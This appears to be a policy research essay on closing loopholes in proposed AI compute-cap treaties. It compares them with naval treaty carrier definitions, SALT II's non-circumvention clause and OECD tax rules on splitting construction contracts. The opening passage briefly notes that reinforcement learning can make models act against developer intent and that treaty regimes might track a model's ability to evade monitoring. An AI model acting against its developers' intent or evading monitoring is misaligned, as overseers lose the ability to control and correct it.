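That shift might be harmful in itself. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make models behave in ways their developers don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and evidence suggests that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Unused improvements in pre-training would also accumulate under a cap, as they would if governments only delayed training runs. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may be enough to turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

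They still call the proposal "good, but less good" than the alternatives. They expect auditors would notice blatant manipulation and companies could tighten the standard over time. They would also limit research into better pre-training. Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, alongside the score.

### Compared with a cap on training compute

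| | Cap on training compute | Cap on research share | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does splitting a training run help? | Yes, unless the totals carry over | No | No |
| Does starting from someone else's weights help? | Yes, unless their training counts | Yes, because it saves compute | No, because the new model inherits the old one's score |
| What can a company leave uncounted? | Other people's training, distillation | Research booked as service or safety work | Post-training |
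| What needs judgment? | Where a run or model ends | Which work advances capabilities | Whether a poor score is genuine |

Better algorithms loosen caps on training compute every year, and both newer limits address this weakness. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, and often far less. Some of these were among the most capable models available. Perplexity reflects better pre-training algorithms, and one employee of the AI testing organisation METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, preferred it to compute for this reason. A cap on research share slows the work that produces these improvements, though it doesn't measure them.

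The drawback of a cap on research share is that outsiders can't check compliance from a total. Billing records don't show whether a job was safety research, so auditors need to see code, data and internal plans. Auditors need less access to check the perplexity limit, as long as companies report honest scores. If they have to look for manipulation, they also need the training code.

Access of that kind is conceivable inside one country, but between rivals it would mean letting Chinese auditors into OpenAI and American auditors into DeepSeek. The AI Futures Project expects that the two governments would have trouble agreeing on auditors, and that each might want more access than domestic rules would require. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), tools that could check what chips are doing without exposing company secrets aren't ready to deploy.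 A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

A cap on research share would be even harder to apply to a government laboratory. The laboratory has no outside customers, so it might count the government's ministries and armed forces as customers. If a defence ministry used the laboratory's models to write better AI software, the same GPU-hours would be both customer service and capabilities research, and the other side's auditors would have to read the ministry's work to learn that the computing was also used for research.

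## Warships under 10,000 tons and the SALT II clause against circumvention

Rival governments have signed numerical limits on their own weapons before, and they had a reason to look for gaps in the limits they wrote. The naval powers of the 1920s defined exactly which ships counted, and had to negotiate again when they found a gap in the definition. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union instead banned circumvention of any kind in the SALT II treaty, but they never agreed on what the ban covered.

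### Carriers that did not count

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to stop a race to build battleships. The treaty also capped total aircraft carrier tonnage at 135,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy (FCDO, 1924).

The treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship "in excess of 10,000 tons" designed only to carry aircraft, according to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand. A smaller ship with a flight deck and aircraft was therefore not legally a carrier. If its guns were no larger than 8 inches, it wasn't a capital ship (the treaty's term for battleships and similar warships) either. It fell under Article XI, which limited every other warship to 10,000 tons but didn't limit their total tonnage. Japan could have built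 ten such ships of 7,900 tons each, nearly as much tonnage as its whole carrier allowance, without using any of that allowance.

The negotiators must have known that small carriers were possible. Japan launched one, the Hosho, of about 7,500 tons, in November 1921, just as the conference opened. It is less clear whether they left such ships out on purpose. They may have grouped them with cruisers, destroyers and other "auxiliary" vessels, whose numbers the treaty failed to restrain, as *Warships After London* (Seaforth Publishing, 2020) describes. Small carriers may also have seemed unimportant in 1922. But by 1925 the American admiral William Sims, quoted in *Carrier Evolution IV*, was arguing that even a small, fast carrier could destroy or disable a battleship by itself.

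Japan declared its two big carriers, the Akagi and the Kaga, at 26,900 tons each, which left 27,200 tons of its allowance. In November 1929 it began building the Ryujo, designed for a standard displacement of about 7,900 tons. Standard displacement, the treaty's measure, includes a ship's crew, weapons and stores but not its fuel. At normal load the Ryujo displaced almost 10,000 tons.

During construction the navy decided that the ship should carry 48 aircraft, so the builders put a second hangar on top of the first. This made the small, narrow hull dangerously top-heavy. After repairs to make it more stable, the ship's standard displacement in 1936 was about 10,400 tons, above the 10,000-ton threshold it had been designed to stay under.

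By then the 10,000-ton threshold no longer mattered, because the same five countries had signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April 1930, five months after work on the Ryujo began. Article 3, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces, replaced the Washington definition with one that covered any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The Hosho and the Ryujo would now take up more than half of the 27,200 tons left in Japan's carrier allowance. Japan built no more ships like the Ryujo, a rather poor carrier and the only one the gap had produced in eight years.

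### Cruisers and tenders

Article XI, in the National Library of New Zealand copy, limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and another article limited their guns to 8 inches. Total cruiser tonnage was not limited, so a navy that built a 7,000-ton cruiser gained nothing and risked meeting a bigger one. All five navies were soon building cruisers with 8-inch guns as close to 10,000 tons as they could, much as Nvidia later designed a chip just under an American export limit. Some of the ships were heavier than their governments declared, which was concealment and a plain breach. The London Treaty later limited the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese cruiser fleets.

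The new carrier definition was easy to apply to a small carrier, but it still depended on the word "exclusive". Under Article 3, a cruiser or destroyer with a landing deck didn't count as a carrier unless it had been designed or adapted exclusively as one, so a ship that was half cruiser and half carrier stayed out of the carrier total. The next naval treaty, in 1936, counted ships "designed or adapted primarily" for aircraft, as NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows. That wording covers more ships, but someone has to decide which of a ship's purposes is primary. Japan had walked out of the talks and wasn't bound by the treaty.

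Japan had also found a method that neither wording dealt with well. In 1933 it began building the Taigei, a submarine tender (a support ship for submarines) designed to be easily converted into a carrier. The ship served as a tender until December 1941, when the navy began the conversion, and it returned a year later as the carrier Ryuho, with room for more than 30 aircraft. The London Treaty had expired at the end of 1936, so the conversion broke no limit. An inspector in 1934 would have found a working submarine tender and could have objected only to what Japan might do with it later.

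### A treaty full of precise rules, and one vague one

The second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced the SALT II treaty, which Presidents Carter and Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, limited each side to a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, it set lower limits for missiles with several separately aimed warheads.

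Most of SALT II dealt with gaps through definitions, as the London Treaty had, but it did so in advance. Under its rules on cruise missiles (pilotless weapons that fly like small aircraft), for example, if one missile of a type had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range. Range meant the distance the missile could fly before its fuel ran out. Unarmed drones were exempt only if they looked different from cruise missiles on the outside. The Soviets feared that the United States would fill converted transport planes with cruise missiles, so Article VIII banned converting any aircraft other than a bomber to carry long-range cruise missiles.

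The two sides spent months on some of these figures. The Soviets wanted every 20 air-launched cruise missiles to count as one multiple-warhead launcher, and the Americans wanted 35. They settled on an average of 28 per bomber.

In Article XII of SALT II, each side undertakes not to circumvent the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". The article has no figures or definitions.

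A joint draft from November 1975, held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, had separate articles on non-circumvention and non-transfer. According to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980), the Soviets insisted in September 1977 on precise non-transfer language to stop either side from giving strategic weapons technology to other countries, and they clearly had American cruise missiles for NATO in mind. In April 1978 they tentatively dropped the demand and accepted a general clause instead. Huisken suggests they may have done so partly because the Americans had shown some willingness to keep nuclear cruise missiles out of Western Europe.

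### Why the allies worried

A protocol to SALT II banned both sides from deploying land-based and sea-based cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. European governments saw those missiles as a possible answer to the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of more than 4,800 kilometres. The treaty counted a land-based missile as intercontinental only if its range was above 5,500 kilometres, so it did not limit the SS-20. The SS-20 was an intercontinental missile, the SS-16, without its third stage, and critics argued that Soviet crews could add the stage within hours. By the end of 1979 the Soviets had about 140 SS-20 launchers in service.

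The allies feared that the temporary ban would become permanent, and that the Soviets would call any American sale of the missiles a circumvention. *European Reactions to SALT II* (1979), published by the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes the German politician Kurt Birrenbach, who called the chance of getting cruise missiles after three years "a highly doubtful prospect".

American officials tried to reassure the allies before and after the signing. In December 1977 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told NATO ministers that the United States had made no commitment to withhold cruise missile technology from its allies, even while the protocol lasted. A paper by the Western European Union (1979), a defence pact of seven countries, lists the clause among the subjects on which the Americans had consulted the pact's members closely. After the signing, the United States told NATO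 that Article XII merely spelled out a duty that every party to a treaty already has and imposed nothing beyond the treaty's specific limits.

British ministers accepted this. According to Hansard (1979), the record of Parliament, Sir Ian Gilmour told the House of Commons in July 1979 that President Carter had said SALT II would not affect existing cooperation within the alliance or prevent cooperation on modernisation. Winston Churchill, an MP and grandson of the wartime prime minister, reasonably asked what Articles XII and XIII did prevent, if they didn't stop the sale or transfer of strategic weapons to third countries. Gilmour replied that Churchill was confused about the clause. Hansard records that in October another minister told the House of Lords that the government was still satisfied.

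The Soviet reading is harder to establish. The Heritage Foundation paper reported that the Soviets thought a transfer of cruise missiles or their technology in any form would break the clause. It cited Paul Nitze, a former American negotiator, who had heard that this included components and blueprints. The Heritage Foundation and Nitze both wanted the treaty changed or rejected, so they had a reason to stress the most alarming reading, and neither quoted a Soviet text. But the reading matches what the Soviets had asked for in 1977. In 1984, after the first American cruise missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet government accused the United States of circumventing SALT II by putting them there. Those missiles stayed under American control, so on the Soviet reading the clause covered more than transfers.

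Article XVII of SALT II sent doubts about compliance to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet officials who could "consider" ambiguous situations. If they disagreed, the treaty gave nobody the power to decide.

### Did Article XII add anything to good faith?

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general law of treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties and "must be performed by them in good faith". The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts this rule as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

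The United States held that Article XII only restated the duty of good faith, which already bars a party from following a treaty's words while defeating its purpose. The negotiating history gives this view some support. The Soviets asked for a ban on transfers and then dropped the demand, so reading the general clause as a ban would give them what they had failed to get.

But courts and lawyers usually assume that every clause has some effect, as the U.S. Supreme Court did when it decided that "willfully" had to add something to the law on splitting cash deposits. In a 1988 case between Nicaragua and Honduras, the International Court of Justice said that good faith governs how states carry out their obligations but doesn't create new ones. SALT II limited only American and Soviet weapons, so without Article XII the United States could have argued that it had no obligation about British missiles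 to perform in good faith. The article's words "through any other state" make that argument much weaker.

Suppose the United States had been at its limit of 2,250 launchers and had moved 100 of them to Britain on paper, with American officers still in charge. Those launchers would still have been American in any honest count, so good faith and the ordinary limits would probably have covered them without Article XII. If it had sold Britain 100 launchers outright, to be used under a joint targeting plan, Article XII would have given the Soviets a much better case than good faith alone. If it had sold only engine blueprints, the Soviets would have had an argument under Article XII, but the Americans could have replied that the treaty didn't limit engines. The clause probably did add a duty in cases like the sale of launchers, but it is hard to say where that duty ended.

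Neither side had to settle the question, because the treaty never came into force. Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Until a country made clear that it didn't intend to join, it had only the weaker duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, as *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* notes. Both sides largely followed the limits anyway until the United States dropped them in 1986.

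### Eight years against two readings

The London definition took eight years and a new conference, but it ended the argument about small carriers. Once the definition applied to a ship "whatever its displacement", Japan could not claim that the Ryujo was not a carrier, and the other governments did not have to prove why Japan had built it. The change was probably easier to agree because it added only two ships to Japan's carrier total, the Hosho and the unfinished Ryujo. If Japan had already had six small carriers in service, it might well have asked for a larger total in return. The London conference also dealt with cruisers, submarines and battleships, so governments had more to offer each other than they would have had in talks on one definition alone.

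Article XII would have applied to a new method of circumvention immediately, without a conference. It was also quicker to agree on than a list of banned transfers, because each government could interpret it differently. Carter could tell the allies that nothing had changed, while Soviet officials could believe that they had kept some control over what NATO received. This would have caused trouble when one side acted on its interpretation. The Soviets could have complained to the commission, retaliated or left the treaty, but they could have done all three without Article XII.

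An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably run into the same disagreement over allies. If an American company gave the weights of a large model to a British laboratory outside the treaty, and the laboratory trained the model past the treaty's compute cap, the American government could call this ordinary cooperation and the Chinese government could call it circumvention through another state. A rule that counted the compute already used to train the model, and applied to any model that a member's company had helped to build, would settle the question before the treaty was signed. The negotiators would then have to argue openly about allied laboratories, and they might fail to agree on a treaty.

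## Building sites under twelve months: a tax treaty threshold and two repairs

Under tax treaties, a foreign company that builds a power station usually owes local tax on the profit only if the site lasts more than twelve months, so construction groups split one long site into several short ones. This is the closest treaty counterpart to splitting a training run. Governments responded with both a precise definition, like the one in the London Naval Treaty, and a general clause, like Article XII of SALT II.

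### Why the limit is twelve months

When a company from one country works in another, both countries may want to tax the profit. Most governments settle this in two-country treaties, many of which follow a model from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under the model, the host country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, which normally means a fixed place of business, such as a factory or a branch office.

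Building sites fit this idea badly because they are temporary and some of them move. A road crew may finish 50 kilometres from where it started. Martín Jiménez (2019), in *Problems of Interpretation of Article 5(3) OECD Model*, traces a special rule for construction back to model treaties of 1943 and 1946. The rule is now a single sentence in the OECD model, Article 5(3), which says a site is a permanent establishment "only if it lasts more than twelve months". According to *INTM264800*, a page of the British tax authority's manual, governments wanted a specific rule because building sites so often caused disputes, and the time limit keeps small projects from being taxed in the host country.

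Other treaties set different limits. The United Nations' *Revised Commentary on Article 5 of the UN Model* (2020) describes a six-month limit, which gives host countries more to tax. HMRC gives the example of a partnership that spends ten months on a site. The first partner's home country has a twelve-month treaty with the host country and the second partner's has a six-month treaty, so the host country can tax only the second partner.

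The counting rules are stricter than the ones in MIRI's draft AI agreement. A site begins when the contractor starts any work in the country, including setting up a planning office, and ends when the contractor finishes or permanently abandons it. Temporary interruptions, such as bad weather or a labour shortage, still count as time on the site. A builder therefore can't get two eleven-month sites by sending the crew home for a month between them. The draft agreement doesn't specify whether a paused training run is still the same run.

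Work under several contracts still counts as one site if it forms a "coherent whole commercially and geographically", but time on unconnected sites isn't added together. A builder could work on five ten-month sites in a row, in different cities, without having a permanent establishment under this rule, unless it kept an office that served them all.

### Two companies, eleven months each

The limit applies to each company separately. A company that signs two eleven-month contracts for the same power station has a 22-month site, but if two companies in the same group sign one contract each, each has an eleven-month site. The customer has to sign with both companies, because if one hired the other as a subcontractor, the subcontractor's time would count as the main contractor's.

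In a May draft report, the OECD (2015) described how contractors on the continental shelf, the seabed off a country's coast, had divided their contracts into parts shorter than twelve months and given each part to a different company in the same group. If a project made a $20 million profit and the host country taxed it at 25%, the split would save $5 million there. The home country might still tax the profit, so the overall saving would depend on its rates.

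The OECD considered two repairs. One was an "automatic" rule that added together the time related companies spent at a site, and the other was a purpose test. Businesses objected to both, but most of those that expressed a preference chose the purpose test. They complained that the automatic rule ignored the legal separation between a parent and its subsidiaries, would be hard to administer, and would affect ordinary business. Supporters of the automatic rule replied that it was more predictable. Companies usually want predictable tax rules, but this one would have predictably led to more tax, while a purpose test left them room to dispute it.

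The OECD's working party made the purpose test the main repair and offered the automatic rule to countries that didn't adopt the test or wanted a firmer rule. The OECD's final report, *Preventing the Artificial Avoidance of Permanent Establishment Status, Action 7* (2015), covers contract splitting between closely related companies. EY (2015) found no fundamental change from the draft.

Governments then put both repairs into a multilateral convention in 2016 to update many two-country treaties without renegotiating each one. The UK Government's *The Double Taxation Relief (Base Erosion and Profit Shifting) Order 2018* (2018) reproduces the convention's text.

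### Adding the months together

Article 14 of the convention, the automatic rule, applies to a company that has worked at a site for more than 30 days in total but has not passed the treaty's time limit. If closely related companies do connected work at the same site during other periods, each longer than 30 days, their time counts toward the company's total.

Suppose a construction group wins a 22-month contract for a power station and gives the first eleven months to Subsidiary A and the last eleven to Subsidiary B. Adding the two periods gives each subsidiary 22 months, which is over the twelve-month limit, so the host country can tax both. This is true whatever the group's reason for dividing the work. The addition only determines whether the time limit has passed, so each company still pays tax on its own profit.

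Under Article 15, two companies are always "closely related" if one holds more than 50% of the other, or if a third party holds more than 50% of both. Otherwise, they are closely related if "all the relevant facts and circumstances" show that one controls the other or that the same people control both. A group that cuts its holding in a company to 49% can therefore still be closely related to it if the group keeps control. By contrast, the suspended American rule on chip exports to affiliates of listed companies relied on the ownership percentage alone.

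The word "connected" also takes some judgment. The OECD's draft suggests that officials look at whether:

- the same customer, or related customers, signed the contracts
- one contract followed logically from another
- a single contract would have covered the work "absent tax planning considerations"
- the work was similar
- the same employees did it

Martín Jiménez objects to the factor about tax planning because a group with a sound commercial reason for two contracts could argue that the work wasn't connected. The automatic rule would then depend on motive, so it would add little to a purpose test.

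Article 14 covers only work at the same site, so a group can still use different companies at different sites. On a plain reading, it adds together only work done in "different periods of time", so if A and B worked side by side for eleven months, the total would be eleven months, not 22. That is reasonable for a limit on how long a builder stays in a country, but a compute cap has to add simultaneous work together, because two data centres running for a month do twice as much training as one.

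### Asking what the arrangement was for

Under the principal purpose test in Article 7 of the convention, a company loses a treaty benefit if it is reasonable to conclude, from all the facts, that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of an arrangement that led to it. The company can still keep the benefit if it establishes that granting it would fit the object and purpose of the treaty provision.

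Here the benefit is the exemption for short sites. To deny it to A and B, the host country's tax authority would work through these steps:

1. It identifies the arrangement, which is the decision to sign two contracts instead of one.
2. It looks for the reasons. The group bid for a single 22-month project and divided it only during negotiations, and each part came in just under the limit.
3. It concludes that the exemption was one of the main reasons, even if there were others.
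4. A and B can answer that the exemption was meant for cases like theirs. That would be difficult, because the exemption is for short projects and this was a long one.

The host can then tax both companies under its own law, as it could under Article 14. The OECD's commentary on its model treaty reaches this result in Example J, a nearly identical case where a parent company builds for eleven months and its newly formed subsidiary builds for eleven more. At the customer's request, the parent is liable for both contracts, so the customer is in effect dealing with one builder. The OECD reasons that allowing the exemption would make the time limit meaningless.

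The tax authority has less to prove than American prosecutors do in cash-structuring cases, who must show a jury that the depositor intended to evade a reporting requirement. It only has to reasonably conclude that getting the treaty benefit was one of the arrangement's main purposes.

### Changing the facts

The two repairs give the same result for A and B but different results when the facts change. In each row of this table, the project still takes 22 months and A still works for the first 11.

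| Who does the last eleven months | A's total under Article 14 | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| B, a new subsidiary of the same parent | 22 months | Host can probably tax both |
| B, a sister company that has installed turbines for decades | 22 months, if the work is connected | Exemption probably survives, because the split has a commercial reason |
| B, in which A's parent holds 49% | 22 months if the parent controls B, otherwise 11 | Depends on the evidence |
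| Twelve new sister companies, for 29 days each | 11 months | Host can almost certainly tax them |
| B, an unrelated firm | 11 months | Depends on why B got the work |

The drawback of Article 14 is that both companies owe tax in the host country if the turbine work counts as connected, even if the group wasn't thinking about tax.

The 29-day companies add nothing to A's total. Twelve periods of 29 days come to 348 days, enough to cover the last eleven months, but only periods longer than 30 days count. The OECD added the 30-day floor because businesses wanted an exception for short visits, and many of them thought 30 days was too short. Two companies alternating 29-day periods would each exceed the twelve-month threshold, because inspectors ignore temporary interruptions and each company's site would last for most of the 22 months.

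The purpose test easily covers the twelve companies, because it is hard to think of a reason to hire a new builder every 29 days other than avoiding the threshold.

Both repairs work less well when the firms are unrelated. If the customer chose two independent builders because each was good at its part, neither has avoided anything. But suppose A won the whole job and passed half of it to B, a competitor, in return for half of B's next long project. Neither firm has a stake in the other, so Article 14 does not apply and only the purpose test is left. That test is broad enough to cover the swap, since it includes arrangements that lead "directly or indirectly" to a benefit, but the tax authority has to find out about the deal first.

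### Who accepted which repair

About a hundred countries and territories have signed the convention. The purpose test is part of its minimum standard against treaty abuse. A government can leave the test out only if its treaties already contain one or it intends to meet the standard another way, mainly with detailed rules on which companies qualify for benefits. In practice, signatories have relied on the purpose test.

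Any government can refuse Article 14 without giving a reason. Of the fifteen countries Martín Jiménez compared, Australia, India, the Netherlands and Norway accepted it, while Belgium, China, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, South Africa, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom refused. A refusal by either country keeps the article out of their treaty, so it could apply to at most six of the 105 pairs among these fifteen. The fifteen aren't a representative sample of the signatories, but they include several of the largest economies.

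A country with the purpose test may refuse Article 14 because it sees no need for it, as the OECD itself had presented the article as an alternative. Martín Jiménez suspects a more self-interested reason, since some of the most powerful construction companies are based in countries that refused. Those countries have effective anti-avoidance laws, so they can protect their tax revenue without Article 14. A developing country that hosts the same companies may have no such laws, or may find them very hard to apply, so the refusal makes contract splitting harder to stop there.

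Australia, the Netherlands and Norway accepted Article 14 but excluded offshore work on natural resources, where the OECD had described the abuse. They probably preferred to rely on separate, stricter rules for that work. According to DLA Piper (2025), the OECD's November 2025 update of its model treaty added an optional article with lower thresholds for natural resources. According to the United Nations (2023), its tax committee has also considered whether to rely on the purpose test or write a specific rule on contract splitting.

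### The purpose test in court

*Jared Mackey and Wade Ritchie Analyze the SC Lowy Case* (2025) describes a ruling by the Delhi bench of India's tax tribunal as apparently the world's first decision on the principal purpose test. SC Lowy, an investment company in Luxembourg, belonged to companies in the Cayman Islands, and India wanted to deny it the benefits of the India–Luxembourg treaty. TMI's *Luxembourg Firm Wins India Tax Treaty Benefits Despite Cayman Ties* reports that the company had a certificate of tax residence, filed tax returns, paid running costs in Luxembourg and invested in countries besides India. The tribunal reasoned that obtaining treaty benefits could not be the principal purpose of a company with real activities of its own.

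Mondaq's *International Tax Update* concludes that tax authorities in India now face a significant burden of proof. The reasoning could also weaken the test against contract splitting. Subsidiary B has real cranes, workers and costs, so it could easily show that it is a genuine business. But the test concerns the purpose of an arrangement, and a genuine business can sign a contract mainly to avoid tax.

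In August 2025 the tribunal's Mumbai bench ruled for an Irish company that leased aircraft. KPMG's *India* (2025) reports that the tax authority couldn't use the purpose test because the Indian government had not issued a separate notification applying the change to its treaty with Ireland, although both countries had ratified the convention. BDO's *India government notification is required to give effect to the MLI provisions* notes that the ruling followed a 2023 decision by India's Supreme Court. The tribunal also thought the company would have passed the test. According to Saraf and Partners' *Non-enforceability of Multilateral Instrument for Tax Treaty benefit denial without valid notification*, the tribunal presumed that the Irish authorities had considered the purpose test before certifying the company as an Irish resident.

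Britain's Court of Appeal considered an older clause of the same type in Burlington Loan Management v HMRC, which concerned the UK–Ireland treaty. Burlington, an Irish company, claimed the treaty's exemption from British tax on interest. HMRC argued that the deal was profitable only because of the tax refund, so the refund must have been a main purpose. The court dismissed HMRC's appeal. Proskauer's *Burlington in the Court of Appeal* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, the clause applies only if a taxpayer seeks a benefit in a way contrary to the treaty's object and purpose. On that reading, the benefit would probably still be denied in Example J, because the OECD objects that the split defeats the purpose of the time limit.

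The tax authorities lost all three cases, but none of them involved a building site.

Critics still find the test hard to predict. Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* reports that the Burlington court thought such a clause could in principle apply to genuine commercial deals, although signs of abuse would remain "highly relevant". RPC's *HMRC's appeal dismissed* criticises the court for missing a chance to explain what counts as a main purpose. The OECD conceded in *Preventing the Granting of Treaty Benefits in Inappropriate Circumstances* that the test has weaknesses as well as strengths.

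The same words can also have different effects in different countries. Martín Jiménez points out that courts in the European Union must read the test in line with EU law on abuse, which differs slightly from it, so a member state and an outside country could disagree about the same contract. After the Mumbai ruling, one party to a treaty may also be able to use the test while the other waits for its government to publish a notice.

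### How far the comparison goes

A compute cap in a treaty would resemble the twelve-month rule in several ways. Governments would agree on the number, companies would do most of the work it limits, and a group could divide that work among its subsidiaries. Article 15 could go into an AI treaty almost unchanged. Inspectors could also use the OECD's tests for connected work, asking whether the same staff ran two training runs, whether one followed logically from the other, and whether the developer would have done them as one run without the cap.

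The main difference in counting is that a building stays in one place, so officials can identify a power station project by its location however many companies work on it. For a model, the equivalent of "the same site" is "the same weights", so officials would need records of each model's ancestry.

A 30-day floor would also be too generous. Thirty days is about 8% of a year, and 8% of a 10^24 FLOP cap is 8 × 10^22. Thirteen companies could each add slightly less than that to the same model and take it past the cap without any company's contribution counting toward another's total. This would be easier for developers than for builders, because developers would only have to pass on a file instead of arranging a new contract and crew for each piece.

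Some governments opted out of Article 14, which shows the risk of making such a clause optional. If governments could opt out of an aggregation rule for training runs, the ones with the largest AI companies would have the most reason to do so, even though the rule would be meant for those companies.

The comparison fails on enforcement. When a group splits a building contract, the site is in the country that loses the tax, so that country's inspectors can visit it and ask for records. HMRC suggests requesting the tendering documents, details of the financing, and a chronology of who made the key decisions. If the inspectors conclude that the contract was split for tax reasons, they can send a bill, which the company must pay or appeal in that country's courts. Those courts can demand evidence from the company and enforce their judgment against its assets.

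A government complaining about a split training run would usually have none of these powers, because the staff, records and chips would be in the other country. A Chinese court could apply a purpose test to a Chinese developer, but Washington would have little reason to trust the result, and the same would be true of Beijing and an American court.

When tax authorities deny a treaty benefit, they can also apply the ordinary domestic tax. British law treats every building site as a permanent establishment, however short, and treaties remove the resulting tax charge only in some cases. A compute cap has no ordinary rule to apply in its place, so its drafters would have to say what happens to a model once officials decide that two runs were really one.

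A late judgment also does less harm in a tax case than under an AI treaty. If a court decides years later that a builder owed tax, the builder can still pay it with interest. A developer that trained a model over the cap could have released the weights by then.

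## Whether anti-circumvention clauses bring judgment back

Governments put a number in a treaty so that nobody has to judge, case by case, whether an activity has gone too far. An anti-circumvention clause seems to undo this, because somebody has to work out why a company or government arranged its activity as it did. In a treaty between rivals, that person works for one of the parties or was appointed with their consent, so the judgment may be biased. It may also come after the developer has finished the model. On this argument, such a clause brings back the bias and delay that drafters chose a compute cap to avoid.

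Scher and colleagues make the usual argument for a numerical threshold, that it pre-empts disputes over the meaning of qualitative words. But their draft treaty also contains rules that require judgment to apply. It bans activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, lets officials pause a training run that shows "worrisome" abilities, and forbids governments from breaking up chip clusters to evade monitoring.

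The argument is strong against clauses that depend on purpose. Other clauses need much less judgment, and drafters can sometimes limit the damage from a bad or late judgment.

### Fixing the law before or after people act

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished a rule, whose content lawmakers decide before people act, from a standard, whose content a judge decides afterwards. "Don't drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "don't drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. The speed limit is harder to write because lawmakers have to work out the right speed in advance, but drivers and courts then spend less effort each time they apply it.

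Whether a precise definition or a vague clause takes less work depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose officials need 1,000 hours to define precisely when a paused training run is still the same run, and ten hours to apply the definition to each case. A clause that bans "artificially" dividing a run might take 50 hours to write and 200 hours per case. The two take the same total time at five cases, and beyond that the definition takes less. American financial institutions file about 20 million cash reports a year, so a precise rule is clearly the better choice there. Under a treaty cap, only a handful of runs might ever raise the question, and the vague clause could take less work.

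But rival governments worry less about the effort of finding the right answer than that the other side isn't looking for it. American negotiators would gladly spend another 10,000 hours on a definition rather than let a Chinese official decide what "artificially" meant, and Chinese negotiators would do the same.

Kaplow also treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from when its content is decided. The EU's list of what counts toward 10^25 FLOP is long, but most of it leaves little for officials to decide later. Drafters can therefore close many gaps by adding detail, for example by requiring each model's total to include the compute used to train the models it was built from. But each new detail also gives developers a new boundary to work around.

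### Why tax law keeps a standard in reserve

David Weisbach's *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) explains how those boundaries cause trouble. A simple tax rule may give the wrong result in a rare case, which does little harm until taxpayers rearrange their affairs to fit that case and it is no longer rare. The government can write another rule for each trick, but Weisbach defended the alternative of keeping the rules simple and adding a vague anti-abuse standard.

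A cap on each training run has the same weakness. It makes splitting the work into forty runs by different companies an obvious way to build a large model. Developers have little reason to do this without the cap, so a drafter could reasonably ignore the possibility.

In *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, a reply to Weisbach, Levmore (1999) largely agreed with him but looked harder at two features. One is that anti-abuse standards work in only one direction. The tax authority can look past a transaction's form and tax its substance, but a taxpayer who picked the wrong form usually can't ask for the same treatment. Levmore compared this to an airline that gives away the seats of passengers who arrive late but owes them nothing if the plane is late. He thought the arrangement sensible, since most taxpayers would not want to pay the higher taxes a two-way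 rule would require.

That defence doesn't carry over to a treaty. The United States and China would each be in the airline's position when the other's laboratory was under suspicion and in the passenger's when its own was. Each would want a broad clause for accusing the other and a narrow one for defending itself, but they would have to sign the same text.

Levmore also suggested hiding part of the rule. A government could announce that it would tax an asset at the lower rate for capital gains if the owner had held it for some minimum period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ended. Taxpayers then couldn't time their sales to just meet the minimum, and the government couldn't adjust the minimum to their transactions. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be sure of the lower rate.

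A compute treaty could use a version of this to choose which models to inspect. Suppose it exempted from inspection any model trained with less than 5 × 10^23 FLOP and banned training above 10^24. At the end of each year, officials would draw a random number between the two and inspect every model above it. A model at 6 × 10^23 would have a 20% chance of inspection, and one at 9.9 × 10^23 a 98% chance. The draw would have to come after training, because if the two governments knew the number in advance, their laboratories might soon learn it. A random threshold wouldn't work for the ban itself, since a developer shouldn't learn in December that a model finished in March was illegal.

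Levmore added that if hidden rules seem unattractive, perhaps the problem of taxpayers adapting is merely annoying. That conclusion is acceptable to a tax authority, which loses some revenue and fixes the rule the next year, but not to Scher and colleagues, who think nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once.

Scholars disagree about how well judges handle vague clauses. American courts have traditionally applied anti-abuse tests that weigh many facts about the taxpayer's case but not the tax statute at issue. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, finds that some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent. *Corporate Shams*, an article in the New York University Law Review, is more favourable, arguing that more than a century of court opinions together show where legal tax planning becomes abuse.

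Both could be right, because a vague clause becomes clearer as judges decide cases under it. But an AI treaty would start with no cases and might produce only a few, many of them secret.

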